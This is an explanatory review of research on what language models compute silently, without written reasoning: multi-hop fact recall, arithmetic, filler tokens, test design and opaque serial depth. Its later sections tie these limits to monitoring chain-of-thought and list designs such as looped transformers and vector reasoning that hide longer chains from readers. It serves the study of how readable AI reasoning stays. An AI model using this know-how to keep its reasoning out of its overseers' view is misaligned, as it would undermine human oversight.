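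Lin and colleagues conclude that language models rely on shortcuts when they reason without writing out the steps. Results in their appendix suggest that training can weaken this reliance. On the hardest five-step problems, where all four variables are subtracted, the small model scored 2% to 3%. A larger, pretrained GPT-2 trained on many more problems reached 44% to 47%, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 40% to 69%, depending on the order of the equations. As with multiplication, the small model's failure doesn't show that transformers in general can't do the task.

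### Solving while reading or while writing

A model allowed to write out its steps could still solve the problem while reading it, then write steps it didn't need to find the answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes to find when the values of A and B become available in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They tested Qwen2.5-7B with three answer formats, and the probes recovered the values before the model had written anything.

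| What the model writes | Correct answers | Probe accuracy for B | Probe accuracy for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| B = 5, A = 6 | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| A = 6 | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

When the model wrote every step, the probes usually couldn't read A until the model reached it in those steps. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B didn't solve the equations any earlier when they were in the easier order, as in "A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A".

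Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of the model's vectors with vectors from other problems. Replacing those in the written steps often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the original problem had little effect. The model therefore relied on the written steps to reach its answer, at least in these small arithmetic problems.

The probes could read more in advance when the model had to write less. This resembles the minimal computation hypothesis of Baeumel and colleagues, in which a model computes early only what its next tokens require. The link is tentative because the solved examples in the prompt also changed with the format.

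In the last two rows, writing the intermediate result "B = 5" first raised accuracy from 77.8% to 99.5%. This is the closest thing in these experiments to writing the lowest digit first, but "B = 5" is not part of the answer the user asked for, so it counts as written reasoning.

### Recalling two facts in a row

A correct answer to a question that chains two facts doesn't prove that the model combined them. The model may have seen the start and end of the chain together in training, which would let it skip the middle. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) removes questions where this might have happened. On the rest, the best models could combine the two facts 80% of the time when the item linking them was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

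Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on fictional facts. With written reasoning, the models could answer questions that joined two of these facts. Without it, they could answer only if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. Models that had learned the facts separately recalled each one perfectly but did no better than chance on the joint question. A revised version of the paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, adds that models can join a fictional fact to one they had already learned in ordinary training.

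The way a model learned a fact affects whether it can use the fact in a chain. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that this matters more for the second hop than the first. Models answer reliably when the second hop resembles second hops in their training data, and fail when it doesn't, even if they have learned the fact. One likely reason is that the model has to look up the second fact at higher layers than it would for a direct question, so a fact learned only from direct questions may not be available there.

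Researchers still disagree about which layers handle each step. Mamidanna and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models retrieved the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones, but they did not see this order in their own tests on sums of three numbers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether each step has its own range of layers even when models chain facts.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier problems reduced the amount of data needed but did not eliminate its growth. So a shortage of suitable training examples may limit a model before its number of layers does.

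### What models could recall by January 2026

Greenblatt's measurements, from 1 January 2026, use facts that models already know from ordinary training. The questions link facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers, award winners and US states. Greenblatt chose chains of loosely related facts so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers, and kept the score for always guessing the most common answer below 5%.

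| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |

With filler tokens after the question, Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%, and Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%. GPT-4, from 2023, reached 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, although it is newer.

The single facts were not the problem. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of them right, and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason first.

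The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a chance of a bit under 10% that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

A second set of questions separates recalling two facts from chaining them. The easier questions ask for the sum of two numbers the model has to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. The model can look up both at the same time. The harder questions ask which element has an atomic number equal to such a sum, so the model must compute the sum before it can look up the element.

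| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Repeating the question helped Opus 4.5 reach these scores, and filler tokens helped Gemini. The harder version uses slightly different facts because it leaves out atomic numbers as inputs, but the drop is far too large for that to explain it. Adding one step that depends on the others eliminated nearly all of Opus 4.5's accuracy.

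When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 solved two-hop and three-hop problems perfectly and four-hop problems more than 75% of the time. The model evidently had enough layers to follow those chains when it could find each item by matching text. Recalling the facts from its weights in the right order was harder.

### A large step with GPT-6 Astra

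Later results exceeded these limits within the year. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new prompts. The questions in one group all end with the same steps. The model must find the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions don't mention Belgrade, so the model has to identify the city first.

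| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The longest river through Ulm, and its last capital | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace, its river and its last capital | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a hop. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 tries per prompt, and the model might have skipped some steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also found much better results on chained look-ups, using a larger set of tasks.

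The reason may be Astra's design. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once in each pass, as McLeish and colleagues' best addition models did (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Looping could solve the problem of facts being stored too low in the stack. If the model finds Belgrade near the top of the block, it can run the same layers again to look up the airport. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping for this reason, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies similar models.

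More depth alone may not explain the improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said Astra's hidden serial depth isn't substantially larger than GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that the repeated chances to retrieve facts matter more than the total number of steps. Nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop, so the improvement could also come from training.

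### How far the lessons from digits carry over

Tokenization and output order clearly affect how models compute sums, but controlled experiments have varied them mostly in arithmetic. The studies of chained equations did not vary tokenization. Lin and colleagues chose remainders so that numbers would not split into several tokens, and Kudo and colleagues used single digits. Mamidanna and colleagues could not apply their method to Qwen or Gemma because those models split numbers into separate digits.

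The layer limit is the safest finding to extend from arithmetic to chained problems, because it comes from the transformer's design and applies to facts as much as to carries. Writing an intermediate result should also help, since it did with both equations and facts. The warning about training still applies, because a failure with one set of facts or equations often disappeared with another.

Tokenization might help explain why years were so much harder than countries as a middle step in a chain of facts, but this is extrapolation. In a model with three-digit tokens, a year such as 1987 takes two tokens, so the model can't treat it as one familiar item, as it might treat France. But years may also be harder because so many different facts share them, and no experiment here separates the two explanations.

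Greenblatt's pairs of questions suggest a simple test for any model, which is to ask it for each fact alone, then for the sum of two facts, and then for something that depends on the sum. If the model fails only the last question, it has the facts and can add them, but it can't finish the addition early enough to use the result. For equations, the test should include steps that subtract a variable, such as b = 3 − a, because a model can solve equations without them by chaining the numbers.

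## Measuring accuracy with written reasoning switched off

To measure what a model can compute without written reasoning, you have to make it answer immediately and check its answers. The results can be misleading if the model still writes intermediate steps, perhaps where you can't see them, or if it fails for a reason unrelated to the calculation, such as misinterpreting the answer format.

### Setting up the test

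The first step is to turn off reasoning and tools. Many services have a reasoning setting, but its lowest level isn't always zero. If you control the start of the reply, you can begin it with an empty, closed reasoning section, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks did with the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). A model with a calculator can multiply numbers of any length, but it may skip the calculator for small products and get them wrong, as Ryoma Sato points out in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026). Its score would then mix its own arithmetic with its use of the calculator.

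With reasoning off, a model can still write its working in the visible reply. If the service lets you begin the reply yourself with "Answer:", the model's next token usually has to be part of the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked to count before answering arithmetic problems, wrote out working in about 60% of its replies. After the researchers discarded those replies, accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When they began the answer for the model, hardly any replies contained working, and accuracy was 57% to 58%. Models tend to write working for the harder problems, so discarding those replies leaves an easier test.

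Some newer services, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, don't let users write the start of the model's reply. In that case, you can put "Answer:" at the end of the question, count any reply that shows working as wrong, and report how many such replies there were.

The next step is to add worked examples that show only the problem and the final answer. In Baherwani and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-397B got 0% of four-digit multiplications right without examples and 90.6% with ten. A tester who left them out might have concluded that the model can't multiply. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, also used ten examples, each presented as an earlier question and reply in the same conversation.

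The number of tokens in each answer shows how many passes the model had and can reveal hidden reasoning. An eight-digit answer takes three tokens in groups of three and eight in single digits, so a reported output of 400 tokens means the model generated more than the answer. The count can also vary between correct answers, because a model may write 1204 or 1,204, and the scoring should accept both.

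Scoring each digit as well as the whole answer shows where the errors are. If a model gets each of eight digits right 95% of the time, independently, it gets 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the answers right. A model that always gets seven digits right and misses the eighth a third of the time has about the same whole-answer accuracy, but it has a much more specific problem, as with GPT-3.5's errors on the fourth digit. Digits are best compared from the units upward, with answers of the wrong length recorded separately, since one missing digit would otherwise make every digit to its left look wrong.

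Finally, accuracy tests need to control for memorized problems. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right on well-known sets of competition problems without reasoning, and did no worse on the harder ones. That suggests the model remembered answers, because a model that was calculating them should do worse as problems get harder. For products of small numbers, Sato counted how often each one appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation between this count and a correct answer was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.04 for the largest, so the small model seems to rely more on memory. For longer numbers, testing on new random problems avoids memorization.

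Everything else should stay the same between conditions, including who runs the model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on Baherwani and colleagues' own machines and 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

A model's accuracy without written reasoning also depends on how much text comes between the problem and the answer, even if that text contains nothing useful. Greenblatt tested this on 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students. The models had to answer immediately. In one condition, the prompt contained the problem five times. In another, the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens.

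| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |

The gains for Opus 4.5 are far too consistent to be chance, but written reasoning raised its accuracy much more, to 90.6%. The gains were larger on generated arithmetic, such as sums and products nested in brackets, where stating the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 46% to 60%.

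Repetition helped more reliably than filler, especially for weaker models. On the generated arithmetic, repetition raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, while counting to 100 lowered it to 31.8%. Very long filler often gave lower accuracy than moderate amounts. Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model to show a measurable gain.

One reader suggested that the prompt's wording might explain the effect. It told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", which might signal that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then tried other wordings on Opus 4.5:

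| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, without the explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The filler tokens themselves made the difference. Their content had little effect on Opus 4.5's accuracy, which was 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum.

### More parallel work, but no more layers

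Each filler token, like any other token, gets its own vector, which goes through every layer and can collect information from the problem. With 300 extra tokens, the model has 300 more positions where it can recall a fact or work out part of a calculation, and the position that produces the answer can attend to all of them.

However, filler doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps, because a result from a high layer still can't reach the lower layers at later positions. Written reasoning gets around this by putting the result into text, which the lower layers then read as input. Filler can't carry the result this way because its next token is always the next number or dot, whatever the model has worked out.

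Filler can still help with problems that require sequential steps, if the model has enough layers for the steps but too little room to do them reliably. Brauer and colleagues gave two open models systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Putting filler before the question didn't help on any of their tasks, which makes sense if the computation at the filler positions depends on the question.

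They then looked inside DeepSeek V3 with a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to see which tokens they resemble. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the filler seems to spread one pass's work over more positions without making the pass deeper.

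To check that the answer depends on this content, Brauer and colleagues paired problems that added the same number to different facts. They replaced what attention can read at one problem's filler positions with the values from the other problem. With 100 dots as filler, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

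### Other explanations for the gains

Readers of Greenblatt's post offered other explanations, not all of which apply to both repetition and filler. Repeating the problem may help because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. In one of the competition problems, two marbles drawn from a bag are both red with probability 1/5 and both blue with probability 1/5. The model can't tell that there are equally many of each colour until it reaches the second 1/5. When it reads the problem again, it has this information from the first word. Counting from 1 to 300 doesn't let the model read the problem again, although the model might copy parts of the problem into the filler positions.

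Another suggestion is that the model uses somewhat different approaches at different positions, and that having several attempts helps. Greenblatt had described the effect as basic meta-cognition, meaning that the model has some control over what it works on at each position, but agreed in the discussion that the cause could be less interesting.

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that some of the gains from filler don't come from work on the problem. On four-digit multiplication without examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they kept the filler positions from reading the problem by blocking attention to everything before them. The filler may have changed how the model spread its attention. Such an effect can't explain the full gain in every model, since Claude Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication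 when filler followed the question and only 1.6 when it came first.

Measuring accuracy both with and without an aid is useful because the plain score can understate what a model can do without written reasoning. Repeating the problem is safer than adding filler, since some kinds of filler break the answer format. Lists of animals cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model started producing very long replies.

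### Silent accuracy in human time

A model's time horizon is the time people need for problems that the model solves half the time. To measure it on the competition problems, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an invitational contest for strong American high-school students. Without written reasoning, and with each problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems it had estimated at three to four minutes.

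Among problems of this length, for example, the model correctly counted the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but it miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (the correct answer is 8).

On this scale, repetition lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models that could benefit from it. The scale makes gains easier to compare between strong and weak models, because equal gains in accuracy, such as from 20% to 26% and from 45% to 51%, may involve problems of very different difficulty.

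The solution times are Opus 4.5's estimates, and nobody timed any students. If the estimates are off by some factor, the horizon is off by the same factor, and Greenblatt considers them nearly meaningless below half a minute. Human time is also a rough guide to what makes a problem hard for a transformer, because a student may spend three minutes on one long calculation or on finding an idea that needs hardly any calculation.

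### Newer models on the same problems

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, with ten examples, on 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations on numbers from −99 to 99. The filler was a count from 1 to 100.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
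| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The asterisks mark models for which the researchers could not write the start of the answer. Opus 4.6 is one of them, and its 30-point gain on nested arithmetic is doubtful because it wrote out its working in about 90% of its replies when asked to count first. The score covers only the remaining replies.

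The models rank very differently on multiplication and nested arithmetic. Qwen3.5-397B is almost perfect at multiplying but gets fewer than a fifth of the nested problems right, so a model's score on one task without written reasoning is a poor predictor of its score on another. GPT-5.5's results mean both tests are now too easy to show its limits, provided its token counts confirm that it answered directly.

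### The zero-error horizon

An average doesn't show where the errors are. Sato proposes measuring the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes at all. Let Tₙ be the set of all problems of size *n* or smaller, and let C be the set of problems the model answers correctly with a fixed prompt when it always picks the most likely token. The zero-error horizon is

ZEH = max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }

For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. It failed at 127 × 82, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414. When asked whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, it had a horizon of four and got 11000 wrong.

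The horizon and the average can disagree. These are Sato's figures for four Qwen2.5 models, with accuracy over all products up to 99 × 99:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 |

The two largest models are equally accurate, but the 72-billion-parameter model makes its first mistake later. The 3-billion-parameter model is more accurate than the 1.5-billion-parameter model but makes its first mistake sooner.

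A model's first wrong answer is often a clue to how it multiplies. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 42 for 1 × 21, which looks like a mistaken recall of 2 × 21. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. The last digit is correct, and the error of 20 looks like a carrying mistake. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 90% in the largest. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory and more on something like long multiplication.

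A single error can lower the horizon sharply, which is useful for a warning but makes small differences hard to interpret. Across five wordings of the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. Sato recommends using the lowest value when safety matters.

The measure also requires testing every problem of a given size, which soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer. There are 8.1 quadrillion ways to pair two eight-digit numbers for addition. A test of long sums therefore has to use a sample, which should deliberately include the kinds of problem the model is most likely to get wrong.

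### A test plan for eight-digit addition

Suppose a model uses left-aligned groups of three. The plan gives it the same sums in four formats, with or without commas and with the highest or lowest digit of the answer first. For 42537182 + 13462865 = 56000047, the digits fall into these tokens (the commas are extra tokens):

- plain, highest first: 425|371|82 + 134|628|65 = 560|000|47
- commas, highest first: 42|537|182 + 13|462|865 = 56|000|047
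- plain, lowest first: 425|371|82 + 134|628|65 = 740|000|65
- commas, lowest first: 42|537|182 + 13|462|865 = 740|000|65

Reversing the answer also changes how its digits are grouped, because the answer then starts with the units and cutting it from the left puts the units, tens and hundreds in one token. In the third format, these groups don't match those in the problem. Comparing the two formats with commas is therefore the fairest test of digit order, and comparing the two with the highest digit first is the fairest test of grouping.

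The sums fall into four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| No carries: every column adds up to 8 or less | 42,513,142 + 21,360,426 = 63,873,568 |
| Separate carries: some columns carry and none adds up to 9 | 42,517,148 + 21,365,427 = 63,882,575 |
| Long chain: the four columns from the hundreds to the hundred thousands add up to 9, and a carry enters from the tens | 42,537,182 + 13,462,865 = 56,000,047 |
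| Chain that never starts: the same four columns add up to 9, but no carry enters | 42,537,182 + 13,462,805 = 55,999,987 |

In the last two kinds, the middle tokens add up to 999 with either grouping (371 + 628 or 537 + 462), so the first token of the answer depends on the last tokens of the problem. The difference shows in the millions digit, which is 6 in one example and 5 in the other. Random sums would rarely test this, because only one in 10,000 has digits that add up to 9 in each of the four columns these middle tokens cover.

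Each kind should include both eight-digit and nine-digit answers, except the first, which has only eight-digit answers because a ninth digit requires a carry. Changing 13,462,865 to 73,462,865, for example, makes the answer 116,000,047. With 200 sums in each of the seven resulting groups, the plan has 1,400 sums and 5,600 answers across the four formats. Ten other sums, covering all the groups and written out in each format, serve as worked examples.

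With 200 sums, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for a score near 50% and 3 points for one near 95%. A model that gets all 200 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

Every format uses the same sums, so you can compare results sum by sum, which is more sensitive than comparing averages. Suppose adding commas raises one group from 150 correct answers to 170. If you treat the two results as separate samples, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. But if the commas fixed 24 wrong answers and made 4 correct answers wrong, the paired comparison gives a difference of (24 − 4) / √(24 + 4) ≈ 3.8 standard errors.

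| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Nearly perfect in all groups and formats | The model can add numbers of this length silently. Try longer ones. |
| Plain, highest first fails mainly on nine-digit answers, and commas fix it | The grouping gets in the way. |
| Commas help equally with both answer lengths | The extra tokens or a familiar format may be helping. Try commas in the wrong places. |
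| With the highest digit first, the millions digit is right about half the time in both chain groups, and other sums are fine | The model doesn't look far enough ahead and guesses the carry. |
| One chain group is nearly perfect and the other nearly all wrong | The model always assumes the same carry. |
| With commas, the chain groups improve when the lowest digit comes first | Looking ahead was the obstacle. |
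| Sums without carries fail even with commas | The model may be matching the wrong digits. Try shorter numbers. |
| The first digits are right and the last ones wrong | The model may be estimating the total. |
| Lowest first fails in every group | The model may be unable to write numbers backwards. |

The reversed-sum result needs a control in which the model writes 100 eight-digit numbers backwards without adding anything. If the model fails at this, its accuracy on reversed sums isn't evidence of how it handles carries. Rerunning the weakest groups with each problem stated five times would also measure how much repetition reduces errors.

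For a model with single-digit tokens, the plan needs only the two formats without commas.

### Common mistakes

Several mistakes can make the results misleading even when the model answered directly:

- Treating a poor score on reversed answers as a limit of the model. Pretrained models have rarely seen numbers written backwards.
- Comparing two models without knowing their tokenizers. One may write an eight-digit answer in three passes and the other in eight, a difference that most of the papers in Baeumel and colleagues' survey left out. If the tokenizers are private, comparisons between formats within each model are safer than comparisons between models.
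- Relying on one prompt. The prompt alone moved the zero-error horizon of one Qwen model by 17.
- Trying one kind of filler and concluding that a model can't use any. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting on multiplication with ten examples, but some other fillers helped it.
- Mixing answer lengths or kinds of carry in one average. If a model always assumes that no carry arrives, it gets every sum in one chain group wrong and every sum in the other right, and the average of 50% looks like guessing.

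## Predicting which tasks can be done silently and which need written steps

A test shows what one model can do on the problems tested. To predict results on other problems or from later models, you also need to know why some work can't fit into a single pass.

### Why long calculations have to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue from two facts about transformers. A pass has a fixed number of layers, and results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers of a later pass only as a written token. So if a calculation needs a longer chain of dependent steps than one pass allows, the model has to write something down partway through, where people can read it.

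This applies only to steps that must happen one after another. A pass can do a huge number of independent steps at once, so a model can still do a large task silently if its parts don't depend on each other.

The argument also requires a way to measure how long a chain is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth, which counts basic operations rather than layers, because they find it unclear what counts as a layer. A step that only rescales a vector might count as a layer or as part of one, and an attention layer performs more sequential operations than a single multiplication does.

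### Defining and calculating opaque serial depth

The definition starts from a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many different circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition takes the shallowest:

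Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all allowed circuits for *f*, of the length of the longest path

A circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this rule, a huge lookup table could replace almost any calculation and make it seem shallow.

The next step is to mark the points that people can read, which are the tokens in an ordinary language model. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, that is the depth of a single pass over the longest text the model accepts.

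Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Operations that follow one another | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply the ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply the ReLU (1) | 4 |
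| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Adding four numbers has a depth of 2 because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. The four units in a layer run in parallel, so the layer counts only once toward the depth.

The same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 for Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest in the family. For a text of T tokens, the larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, so doubling the text's length adds only 20.

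### Why 11,662 is a loose upper bound

A depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning. Most of the count comes from adding up the entries of long vectors. A later document by Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, gives an approximate formula for ordinary transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ vector length + log₂ text length + 17)

With vectors of 4,096 entries and a text of 8,192 tokens, each layer has a depth of 4 × 12 + 13 + 17 = 78. A 32-layer model therefore has a depth of about 2,500, but only 32 layers in which to build one result on another.

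The bound is also loose because it describes one known circuit, and a shallower one may exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a program that automatically calculated a depth of 14,856 for the same 27-billion-parameter model. The program misses some shortcuts, such as including a constant in a long sum instead of adding it afterwards.

Finally, a trained model may use little of its depth. Bai and colleagues trained two models with two layers each, and one got almost every product wrong while the other got them all right.

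This Gemma model cannot do a task in one pass if the task needs a chain of more than 11,662 basic operations. But for ordinary tasks there is no proof that they need that many, so the measure is more useful for comparing designs.

### Designs that would hide longer chains

Opaque serial depth grows quickly when a model can pass information forward without turning it into text:

| Design | What stays unreadable | Effect on depth |
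|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One pass | Grows with the number of layers and only slightly with text length |
| Looped transformer | Repeated runs of the layers within a pass | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Classic recurrent network | A hidden state carried from token to token | Grows in line with text length |
| Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens | Every reasoning step | Multiplied by the number of steps |
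| Memory that stores vectors | Everything the model stores and reads back | No fixed limit |

If the largest Gemma 3 model reasoned for 1,000 steps in vectors, the bound on its depth would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. By comparison, Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in writing and has a depth above 17,000.

Mamba and DeltaNet models also carry a state from token to token, but a circuit can compute that state largely in parallel, so their depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Looping doesn't have to increase depth, since a 60-layer model that runs its layers twice has about the same depth as a 120-layer model that runs them once.

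Redwood Research notes that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and considers greater serial depth a plausible contributor. However, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that the model's hidden serial depth isn't substantially larger than GPT-4's. Nobody outside the company can calculate that depth without details of the design.

The result also depends on which tokens count as readable. Redwood Research counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them as ordinary language, even if later training made its reasoning garbled. With this definition, the depth can be calculated before training starts, but a model with low depth may still write text that people can't follow.

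### What circuits of fixed depth can do

Complexity theory asks a related question: which problems can a circuit solve if the input grows but the depth stays the same? The circuit may use more gates for longer inputs, but only polynomially many. *LED* (2026) defines three relevant classes of problems:

- AC⁰: fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰: the same, plus majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1.
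- NC¹: gates with few inputs, but a depth that can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in AC⁰ is also in TC⁰, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. According to *LED*, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length, and only problems in AC⁰ if its precision is fixed. Both limits still hold if the model writes reasoning steps whose number grows logarithmically with input length.

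Addition is in AC⁰, although the school method goes through the columns one by one. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more by itself and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 457 + 346, the units add up to 13 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry. A circuit can check every column where the carry could start at the same time, so its depth does not grow with the number of digits.

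Multiplication is harder than addition because each column adds up many digit products. Majority gates can count and add these products in a fixed number of rounds, which puts multiplication in TC⁰. So neither task requires a chain of steps that grows with the length of the numbers.

A task's being in TC⁰ doesn't guarantee that a transformer can learn it. Altabaa and colleagues compared experimental results with the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it's easy. Many "easy" predictions mean only that the theory doesn't rule the task out, or that somebody built a solution by hand.

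A task can also be hard, as predicted, but for a different reason. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, is not in AC⁰. But Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers couldn't learn even their training examples, which points to a problem with training. The circuit limit also can't explain GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000, because it concerns inputs of growing length, and a small circuit can easily compute the parity of five digits.

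### Keeping track of things that change places

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping them. To find where each cup ends up, you have to combine all the swaps, and their order matters. Theorists call this the word problem for S₅, the group of all rearrangements of five items.

This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes are different. If they are, a transformer of fixed depth can't track the cups over arbitrarily long inputs, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains.

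The theory only implies that, for any fixed number of layers, some sequences of swaps are too long to work out in one pass. A model with enough layers might still handle 1,000 swaps. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so the model could combine the 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, then 250, and so on, reaching the answer in ten rounds.

Many tracking tasks are easier than this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program:

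| Level | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| 2 | Replace it with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
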